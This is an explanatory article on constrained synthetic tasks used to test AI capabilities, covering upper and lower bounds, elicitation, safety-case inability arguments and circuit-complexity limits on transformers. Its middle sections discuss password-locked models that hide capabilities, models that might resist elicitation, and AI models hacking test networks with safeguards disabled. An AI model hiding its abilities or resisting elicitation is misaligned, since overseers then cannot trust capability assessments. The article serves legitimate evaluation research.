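# Constrained synthetic tasks as diagnostics for AI capabilities: what they show and where they mislead

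## What a constrained synthetic task is

A constrained synthetic task is an artificial test of an AI model. A program usually writes the questions, and the tester restricts what the model sees and may do so that the outcome depends on one skill. Typical examples are puzzles with a few fixed rules, lookups in an invented list, and long chains of simple arithmetic. These tasks have little practical use themselves, but researchers use them to learn about a broader target capability, which may be a general ability such as planning or a piece of real work such as carrying out a written procedure. Failures in real work are hard to diagnose because it requires too many skills at once.

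A constrained synthetic task has four parts. The generator is a program that produces the items (individual questions), usually with some randomness so that each run gives new ones. The difficulty parameter is a number the tester can raise, such as the number of disks in a puzzle or the length of a text, to make items harder without changing the rules. The checker is a program that decides whether an answer is right. The limits set how long the model may work, which tools it may use and what form its answer must take.

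### The models under test

Most of the models in question are language models, neural networks trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a single symbol. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its own output. Many of the models that Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) tested in *BABILong* had windows of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

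A model can answer immediately, or it can first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train it to do this largely by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check.

Testers use these tasks in two ways. Some train a small network from scratch on only the task, to find out what its design (architecture) can learn. Others give the task to a model that has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. A small network that fails has not learned the rule despite many thousands of chances, but a pretrained model that fails may have the skill and not use it, for example because of how the instructions were worded or because the answer ran too long.

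### One small example, and a larger one

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, give this item:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

In associative recall, a model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must produce the value paired with that key. Given "A 7 C 3 F 1 B 9 C", where the letters are keys and the digits are values, the answer is 3. Researchers have long used the task to compare architectures. A few lines of code can generate an example by drawing four different letters, attaching a digit to each, writing the pairs in a row and repeating one of the letters at the end. Checking the answer only requires comparing two tokens. The limits are strict because the model must answer with its very next token, which leaves no room to copy out the list and search it.

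The generator draws a new pairing for every item. C goes with 3 here and may go with 7 in the next, so nothing the model has learned about C beforehand helps. A model that had only learned to guess a digit from the list would be right about a quarter of the time here, and about 3% of the time with 32 pairs, the number in Arora and colleagues' main experiment.

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, use several variants of this lookup, each of which brings in one further demand. Adapted to the small example, and with a longer list as the simplest change of all, they look like this:

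| Change | Item and answer | What now decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More pairs | A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 K 7 B 4 C → 3 | How many pairings the model can keep apart |
| Noise symbols | A 2 # C 3 % # F 9 D 1 C → 3 | Ignoring what is irrelevant |
| Longer keys | A B 2 C F 3 C D 9 C F → 3 | Treating neighbouring symbols as one unit |
| Several queries | A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C A → 3, 2 | Keeping the whole list available, not one pair |
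| Copying in place of lookup | A # C # # F → A C F | Remembering order |

Arora and colleagues add a version in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. A network that passes the plain task but fails this one may have learned only to repeat whatever followed the earlier C, without learning that keys and values form pairs. Such comparisons work only if the tester changes one thing at a time.

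Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, built a larger task from the same parts for models that were already trained. Each item is a written procedure with two input numbers, S₁ and S₂. Every later value comes from one operation on two earlier ones, Sₜ = Sᵢ ∘ Sⱼ, where ∘ is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A short procedure might be S₃ = S₁ + S₂, S₄ = S₃ − S₂, S₅ = S₄ ÷ S₂, S₆ = S₅ × S₃, S₇ = S₆ − S₄. With inputs 4 and 2, the values are 6, 4, 2, 12 and 8, so the answer is 8. Procedures have 5 to 95 steps, and a separate setting, the look-back, limits how far back a step can go for its numbers. A small program runs each procedure to get the right answer. The model has to put its result between two answer tags, and the checker scores the first result it finds there. Output is limited to 32,768 tokens, though the team reran any item on which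 a model hit that limit without answering.

Averaged over 15 models, accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. Some of the drop may come from harder arithmetic rather than from length itself, because long runs of multiplication can produce enormous numbers and the team deliberately kept such cases in.

A score on a constrained task depends on the limits as well as the model, so the limits deserve as much attention as the test items. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover by trying things out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry forward notes of its own choosing. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that the same model scored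 99.9% with OpenAI's harness.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

An exam-style benchmark is a fixed collection of questions, such as MMLU, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, or MATH, which consists of competition problems. The questions tend to mix knowledge with skill, and no single number controls their difficulty. Because the collection is fixed, its answers can end up in a model's training data once they are on the web, which researchers call contamination. *DRBENCHER* (2026) mentions that leading models have also identified, on their own, which benchmark they were taking and found the answer key.

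A realistic simulation of work, such as a mock office with files, messages and a vague request, is closer to the target capability than any lookup task. That realism also makes it harder to tell why a model failed.

Questions that a language model has written are synthetic in the everyday sense, but no program guarantees their answers. *InfoSynth* (2026) points out that the model acting as judge may be unable to solve the questions reliably, in which case the answer key will contain mistakes. Models that answer questions well also do not necessarily design them well. *BenchBench* (Zheng and Liu, 2026) found a rank correlation of only about 0.37 between the two abilities, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a middle way, in which a language model writes the code for the generator and the checker, and the code then produces the items. That fits the definition as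 long as someone has tested the code.

Other cases are harder to classify, but a puzzle told as a story usually counts as a constrained synthetic task because the story doesn't affect the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) uses a river-crossing puzzle in which actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. A program could replace the actors and agents with knights and squires without changing the legal moves.

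A school mathematics problem with new numbers is perhaps partly a constrained synthetic task. A template generates the problems and a formula checks the answers, but new numbers don't necessarily make the problem harder, and the model still has to understand everyday language about apples or train fares.

A simulated computer network that an AI agent has to break into mostly falls outside the definition of a constrained synthetic task, even though software can build the network and check whether the agent got in. The agent has to scan machines, write code, guess administrators' habits and keep track of all this over many steps, so a failure does not show which of these went wrong. If the tester reduced the network to a bare map and asked only for a route from one machine to another, it would be a constrained synthetic task.

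### Why testers use them

The main attraction of constrained synthetic tasks is probably control over difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023 under the same rules. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers a library of more than 100 generators with separate settings for difficulty, structure and style. The style settings cover things like variable names, which ought to make no difference. If a score changes when only the style does, it depends on something other than the intended skill. A higher setting does not always mean a harder item. *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of reasoning with conclusions that later information can overturn, has fifteen levels that grow richer in structure, but it does not present them as a calibrated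 scale of difficulty.

These tasks can also be scored exactly. A simulator can replay a model's solution move by move to find the first illegal one, and it can accept any valid route, whereas an answer key would list only one. The items are self-contained, so a model does not fail because it lacks a fact about history or chemistry. The tests also take little compute. Poli and colleagues compare theirs, which need minutes of training, to unit tests in software engineering. Panda and colleagues needed roughly 300 hours of processor time for 15 finished models and 55,000 items.

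A constrained synthetic task can also supply fresh items, which makes it hard for a model to succeed by remembering answers. Fresh items protect much less against practice on the same kind of item. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet considered it a weakness to generate every item from a single master program, because anyone who reconstructs that program can solve all the items without any broader ability.

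A generator can also have bugs, and a single bug can spoil thousands of items. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, audited their own 50 generators and several other collections, and found subtle mismatches between the problem the program produced, the text given to the model, the expected answer and the scoring.

### From bAbI to the puzzles of 2025

Researchers have long used artificial problems in machine learning, but the current line of such tasks for language starts more or less with bAbI. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as twenty sets of questions about tiny stories. A simulator moves characters and objects around a small world and describes what happens, and the model has to answer questions such as where the football is, given that John has picked it up and that John is in the playground. Each set tests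 one skill, such as counting or finding a path, to show which skills a learning method lacks. The team set the pass mark at 95%, which they admitted was arbitrary. The best network in the paper, trained with extra hints about which sentences mattered, averaged 93% but scored only 36% on path finding.

Weston and colleagues wrote that a system that solved all twenty sets would not necessarily be close to full reasoning, but that one that failed a set would probably also fail on real tasks of the same sort. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (2016) presented the first network to solve every set, using 10,000 training questions for each, and reported considerably worse results with 1,000. Pretrained language models still had an uneven record in 2024. When Kuratov and colleagues tested a range of them on the questions, median accuracy was 99% with one relevant fact, 64%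 with two and 38% with three. Many of these were small open models, but the best score with three facts was still below 80%.

A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, tested whether neural networks can do the same. Their SCAN tasks consist of 20,910 commands in a toy language of 13 words. Each command has one correct translation into actions, so "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump. Networks trained from scratch got up to 99.8% right when the test commands were a random fifth of the total. The best result fell to 20.8% when the test called for longer action sequences than any in training, and to 1.2% when training showed "jump" only on its own and the test used it in combinations.

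A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), held that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. Large language models later solved the tasks with the help of specialized prompting. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the prompt contains 8 examples of how to split a long command into short ones and 14 of how to translate the short ones. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% with a standard prompt and 99.7% with the newer methods. The test differed from the earlier experiment because GPT-3 had presumably already been trained on text that used the English word "jump" in many combinations, whereas Lake and Baroni's networks were trained from scratch.

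Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) followed in 2019. He designed it to measure how well a system handles an unfamiliar rule given very few examples. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the test-taker has to build the output for a new input, including working out its size. Grids go up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours. The original rules allowed three attempts, and only an exact match counted. The puzzles assume no language or facts about the world, only notions that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Of the 1,000 puzzles, 400 were for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 for private evaluation. ARC is a borderline case of a constrained synthetic task because Chollet made most of the puzzles without a generator, for the reason given above, and no numerical setting controls their difficulty.

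Chollet judged that no technique available in 2019 could make progress on the original ARC set, now called ARC-AGI-1 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, has also been largely solved. Frieder's entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with an open model and no internet access.

As context windows grew, testers wanted to know whether models could use all of that space. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides one odd sentence, often containing a "magic number", in a long run of essays and then asks the model for it. Kuratov and colleagues observed that by 2024 new models often scored perfectly. The original version also graded answers loosely, using a language model to score them from 1 to 10. Their replacement, BABILong, scatters the bAbI sentences through long books. On this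 test, popular models of that year effectively used only 10 to 20% of their context windows.

Researchers returned to puzzles when reasoning models appeared. Shojaee and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi, river crossing and two other puzzles to test how well long chains of thought help a model as problems grow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell almost to zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which the team took as evidence of a basic limit on such models. Panda and colleagues cite follow-up work in which the results varied substantially with the design of the puzzle.

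## How a test score is supposed to bound what a model can do

Shojaee and colleagues took near-zero accuracy on large puzzles as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning models. They inferred an upper bound from failure, concluding that the models can do no more than this. Researchers infer a lower bound when they conclude from a model's success that it can do at least this much. Both inferences need premises beyond the score, about the items, the model and the target capability.

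Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can run its monthly payroll, which takes 95 written steps. A tester gives the model 25 arithmetic procedures of that length, like those of Panda and colleagues, and the model gets every one wrong.

### From failure to an upper bound

The tester concludes that the model cannot run the payroll. That argument has four premises:

1. Every item has a right answer, and the checker recognises it.
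2. The model did as well on the test as it can.
3. Running the payroll requires the skill that the test measures.
4. Real use offers no other route to the result, such as a tool, a helper or a way of splitting the work.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows. But any one of them can be false while the others are true.

Faulty items would be the simplest explanation for the failures. A procedure might divide by zero halfway through, so that every model fails it, or the checker might score a provisional answer instead of the corrected one below it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model can fail a single item because of ambiguous wording, trouble extracting the answer or unstable output, and treats one such failure as an observation that still needs a diagnosis. The tester can rule out most of these problems by solving every item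 with a separate program, testing the checker on answers known to be right or wrong, and reading a sample of the failed attempts.

Even if the items are sound, the model may be capable of a better score. It might have tried to do the sums without writing them down, or run out of space. If it still fails with other prompts, more space and some training on similar procedures, the result is more likely to be its best. Psychologists have made the same kind of check on animals. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that could be because of the shape of their vocal tract. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes a project that got around this by teaching sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the underlying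 capacity for language.

A model may also lack the tested skill and not need it. The test can require arithmetic with enormous numbers, whereas a payroll mostly involves adding up hours and subtracting tax. One way to check whether the model needs the skill is to supply that skill's results. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, measures success on a task with nothing supplied, with the correct results of the prerequisite steps, and with false ones. For the payroll, the tester would give the model the correct running totals. If it then finished the payroll, the missing skill was probably what had stopped it. If false totals didn't reduce its success, the model must be able to reach the result without relying on them.

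The link between test score and capability is looser for a broad capability such as reasoning. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that reasoning is a pattern of relations to many narrow tasks and to neighbouring capabilities such as memory, so no single task can represent it.

Perhaps the hardest premise to support is that a model in real use has no other way to do the task. A model that cannot do 95 calculations in a row may be able to write a program that does them, or do them in ten separate parts. The tester can try these methods, but cannot try every method that users might think of.

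### From success to a lower bound

Now suppose the model gets all 25 procedures right. The argument that it can run the payroll also has four premises:

1. The checker accepts only right answers.
2. The model used the tested skill, and did not succeed through luck, memory or a shortcut.
3. That skill is enough to run the payroll.
4. The conditions of real use are no harder than those of the test.

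This argument doesn't need the premise that the result is the model's best, because a success with a poor prompt is still a success.

Luck is unlikely to explain a perfect score, since a guess will almost never match a long number 25 times, and fresh items keep the model from relying on memorized answers. But running a payroll also requires noticing that an employee left halfway through the month and working out what to do when two records disagree. A perfect score therefore supports a lower bound on the model's ability to carry out long arithmetic procedures, but it is only modest evidence that the model can run a payroll.

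A test that looks more like the target reduces this problem without removing it. For example, the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, builds simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, for AI models to attack. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, a company network with no deliberately planted way in. The network's design had gone through a security review, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the models had to find and exploit an attack path without human help. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' use for hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

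GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

These results put a lower bound on what the two Astra models can do against a well-secured network that nobody is defending. Extending that bound to a company with a security team requires assuming that defenders and a normal starting position make no difference.

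### Why the two arguments are not symmetrical

A model can show that it can do a task by succeeding under one set of conditions, but an upper bound on its ability must hold under every set of conditions that matters. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can show a system has a dangerous ability by letting it perform the relevant tasks, but that a failure may only mean the system did not reveal what it can do.

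When a model fails a narrow task, the result can support a strong conclusion about a large job, provided the failure reflects a real lack of the skill and the job needs that skill. If running a payroll requires ten skills, a model that lacks any one of them cannot do it. Having one of the skills is little evidence that the model has the other nine, so success on a narrow task mainly supports a conclusion about the task itself.

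### Zero successes

Failure also has a statistical problem, since a model that never succeeded in the test might still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate *p* is roughly 3/*n*. If the true rate were above the bound, a run without a single success would happen less than 5% of the time. The estimate works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

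| Attempts, all failures | Exact upper limit | Three divided by *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So the 25 failures in the payroll example are compatible with a model that solves one procedure in nine. A tester who makes very few attempts may miss a capability altogether. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier range "The Last Ones", did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, three attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

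The same arithmetic gives a lower limit when a model succeeds on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 12 out of 12, so the 95% lower limit on its success rate is about 78%, although only for that one network under those conditions.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test items resemble the ones the conclusion covers. If a model's output has no randomness, 300 attempts at one item provide no more information than one. If a bug in the checker made all 300 attempts fail, the calculation would still give a limit of 1%.

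An upper limit of 1% on a model's success rate may not be reassuring. If the rate is 1%, someone who can try 300 times and recognise a correct result has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of success. It treats success as practically impossible where that chance is vanishingly small, and as reliable where it is above a chosen threshold. Results vary widely on tasks between the two. A run of failures can rule out reliable success fairly quickly, but it cannot show whether success is practically impossible or only rare.

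### Bounds under stated conditions

A defender of upper bounds can reply that the conclusion should include the test conditions. The tester in the payroll example would then claim only that this model solves at most about 11% of such procedures when it works unaided, in one pass and with this prompt. That claim stays true if someone later gives the model a calculator. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with the standard harness is still correct for that harness, even though the model scored higher with OpenAI's.

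This reply seems right, and it removes two of the disputed premises, that the result is the model's best and that real use offers no other route. But the stated conditions must include the prompt. Otherwise "unaided, in one pass" covers every possible prompt, and the tester again has to show that none of them would have worked better. The AI Security Institute includes one condition in its results by plotting the number of steps models complete in "The Last Ones" against the number of tokens they use, up to 100 million.

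A bound of this kind may not answer the company's question, though it does if the test conditions match those of real use, as they would for an app in which the model answers in one pass without tools. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish a model's general ability from its ability in a particular deployment. They imagine a content filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model and filter together lack the harmful ability, although the model on its own still has it.

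Such a bound also depends on who controls the conditions. A company can make sure its own app has no tools, but it cannot impose that restriction on people who download the model and run it themselves.

### What it means to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin start from an old idea in philosophy, that people can do whatever they would succeed in doing if they tried. In their version, a model has an ability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". These conditions include the prompt, the method for choosing each token and other surrounding software. "Trying" means only that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task, and doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

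One proposed way to test whether a model is actually performing a task is to change the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would get the original question right but fail the first check. The tester discards answers that fail the checks and looks at how reliably the model succeeds on the rest.

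One advantage of this account is that it doesn't treat refusals as inability or memorised answers as ability. But if the tester has to discard most of the answers, few remain to judge from, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases. A test of outputs also cannot distinguish two abilities that would always produce the same outputs. Finally, a model lacks an ability only if no set of background conditions leads to reliable success, so an upper bound would have to rule out every set, and a tester can try only some of them.

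Taken literally, "some set of background conditions" is also very broad, since it allows a prompt that contains the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter rule. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if it does so with some reasonable prompt. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French dictionary.

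*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead uses average performance across prompts. It counts a capability as present if the average stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes in wording. A capability is latent if prompting or steering (directly adjusting the model's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. If a model succeeds reliably with one unusual but reasonable prompt and fails with fifty ordinary ones, it has the capability according to Greenblatt and colleagues, but the capability is at most latent under the averaging definition.

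The right choice probably depends on the purpose. For a dangerous ability, even one working prompt matters, because people can share it. The company with the payroll has more use for the average over prompts its staff would write.

### Bringing out a model's best performance

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and it is hard to study because testers rarely know what that best is. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, mostly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The tasks included writing code, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

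On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one type of problem also unlocked others, even when they had a different password. When the team had no good demonstrations but could still recognise good answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, often worked too.

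Even here, the method did not always restore full performance. When the demonstrations were often wrong, performance stayed below its full level no matter how many the team used. When the models trained on reference answers, their performance at finding faults in code never quite returned to its level with the password. These were also small models from 2024, most with about 7 billion parameters, and an ability that training has deliberately hidden may be easier to recover than one that has never appeared.

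Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who provide the demonstrations. That concern has become more pressing because the two Astra models found attack paths in the Zero Energy test that the institute had not put there. A demonstration by the institute's staff might not have included those paths.

Fine-tuning also doesn't measure what a model could do with better tools or a better harness, which newer evidence suggests can matter a great deal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that the consulting firm tested the models on breaking into a live network and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness then closed the gap. The original failures were therefore poor evidence of what the other models could do, even though they all faced the same network.

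### Inability arguments in safety assessments

The argument from failure matters most when developers use it to show that a model is safe. Clymer and colleagues describe how it could fit into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if used in a particular setting. An inability argument holds that the system is too weak to cause one in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.

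Nobody can safely test whether a model can develop a biological weapon, so testers use an easier proxy task, such as answering questions on the subject. A model that fails the easier task presumably cannot do the dangerous one. In another example, the dangerous outcome is an AI system that survives and makes money on the internet by itself, and the proxy task is to set up an account on an online marketplace for small jobs.

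The argument needs much the same support as the conclusion about the payroll. Every dangerous strategy must require success on the proxy tasks, and the model must fail those tasks even after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning must also reliably bring out what the model can do. Clymer and colleagues give several reasons it might not. For example, the model could succeed by a method other than the one demonstrated, or a sufficiently advanced model could resist the training. The people looking for dangerous strategies must be about as good at finding them as malicious users and the AI system itself. And the model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns from experience or others modify it.

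Because some of these claims are so hard to establish, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. If a model fails even at much easier versions of a dangerous task, small errors in the argument matter less. Partial progress, which a pass/fail record leaves out, helps measure this margin. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones"; Claude Opus 4.6 did less well but still got through an average of 16 of the 32 steps.

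A margin is only as reliable as the difficulty scale it is based on. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, all involving real software and hardware. Its low score on the easy challenges therefore did not indicate that it would do even worse on the hard ones.

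*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that developers were relying primarily on inability arguments. It described a typical procedure, in which testers break a dangerous ability into component capabilities, estimate from test tasks how likely the model is to have each, and combine the estimates. If a plan needs five components and the model has a 50% chance of having each, multiplying gives about a 3% chance that it has all five. But if models that have one component tend to have them all, the chance could be close to 50%. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched an inability argument based on a set of capability limits that the system must not cross, and said that such a case might not be sufficient even for near-future systems.

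Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability first and to turn to control measures, such as monitoring, as systems became more capable. This has begun to happen in cybersecurity. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said the model's early test results were too strong to rule out Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI responded with more testing of its safeguards and security controls.

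Such assessments still rely partly on failures, but testers can describe them more modestly. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of Irregular's easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard. For the elite level, Irregular reports only that neither model solved a challenge, which leaves open whether GPT-6 Astra could solve one with more attempts or a better harness.

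## Limits that can be proved from a model's architecture

A mathematical proof about an architecture can set an upper bound on what a model can do without relying on failed attempts. The proof covers every prompt and every possible setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so neither better prompting nor more training can get the model past that bound.

Five balls sit in slots 1 to 5, in the order red, blue, green, yellow, white. The balls in slots 1 and 3 are swapped, then those in slots 3 and 5, then those in slots 4 and 2. The task is to say where the red ball ends up. It moves to slot 3 and then to slot 5, and the final order is green, yellow, white, blue, red. The number of swaps sets the difficulty. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so a few lines of code with very little memory can track the balls through any number of swaps. In *The Illusion of State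 in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show that the same structure occurs in following chess moves, running computer code and keeping track of who holds which coin in a story.

### Circuits of fixed depth

The proofs compare a neural network with a Boolean circuit, which is a network of simple gates that each take in bits (zeros and ones) and put out one bit. An AND gate puts out 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate puts out 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps it needs when gates at the same level work simultaneously. Because each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length.

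TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuit families can solve when their depth stays constant and their size grows at most polynomially with input length. The gates can take any number of inputs. They include threshold gates, which output 1 when at least *k* of their inputs are 1, so a single gate can find the majority of a million votes.

NC¹ is the class of problems solvable by circuits in which each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling that length adds only a fixed number of levels. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

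The five-ball game is in NC¹ because a circuit can combine swaps. Swapping slots 1 and 3 and then slots 3 and 5 amounts to one rearrangement, which the circuit can look up in a table of 120 by 120 entries. If it combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, 1,000 swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. A game of 2,000 swaps takes eleven rounds. Nobody knows whether a cleverer circuit could use the same number of rounds however long the game is.

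### Why a transformer is in TC⁰

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, passes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. For each token, it takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, a step called attention, and then does a small calculation on that token alone. A longer text therefore means more work within each layer but no extra layers, much as in a constant-depth circuit.

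The hard part of fitting one layer into a fixed number of gate levels is adding up a list of numbers that gets longer with the text. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that threshold circuits can do this in constant depth if the number of bits used to store each number grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. If one layer took ten levels of gates, a model with 80 layers would take 800, whether the text had a hundred tokens or a million. So a transformer that answers in a single pass, without writing intermediate steps, can solve only problems in TC⁰.

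### Why five objects are enough

David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five objects is complete for NC¹. This means the task is in NC¹ and a very simple circuit can translate any other NC¹ problem into it. Anything that tracks five objects correctly for inputs of every length can therefore be used to solve any other problem in NC¹.

The translation represents "true" by moving the balls and "false" by leaving them where they are. Suppose that P's move rotates the balls in slots 1, 2 and 3 if the statement P is true, and Q's move rotates those in slots 3, 4 and 5 if Q is true. To represent "P and Q", the translation makes P's move, then Q's, then undoes P's, then undoes Q's. If either statement is false, the other's move and its undoing cancel out, and the balls end up where they started. If both are true, the moves don't cancel, because the two rotations share slot 3, and the balls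 in slots 2, 3 and 5 end up rotated.

The result is again a rotation of three balls, so it can serve as one part of a larger statement. Adding a reverse rotation at the end negates a statement. Each "and" makes the sequence at most four times as long as its longer part, so a statement *d* levels deep takes at most about 4ᵈ moves, which is *n*² when the depth is log₂ *n*.

The four-ball game is in TC⁰. With four balls, any two different groups of three slots have two slots in common, and repeated nesting eventually gives a sequence that moves nothing.

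If a transformer could track five balls through sequences of any length in a single pass, constant-depth circuits could solve every problem in NC¹. The class of problems these circuits can solve would then be the same as NC¹, so if the two classes differ, no such transformer exists.

### Whether the classes differ

Most specialists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, November 10, 2026) still lists the question as open. AI has answered many related questions in the past few months, but the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October release, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), don't include this separation. The release does include a stronger lower bound on the size of depth-three circuits, described in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit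 Hardness* (2026), but those circuits have no threshold gates and so are weaker than the ones in TC⁰.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. Theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, where circuits work on bits. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because both lie inside P.

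A widely held conjecture can also be false. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in the field had assumed. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, the proof that transformers can't track the balls would fail. Some constant-depth circuit could then track them, but a transformer still might not be able to, because not every such circuit corresponds to a transformer.

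### Models that carry a state

A natural remedy would be a network that reads the swaps one at a time and updates a running record. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba appear to do this. After each token they compute a new state from the old one,

*hᵢ* = *Aᵢhᵢ₋₁* + *Bᵢxᵢ*,

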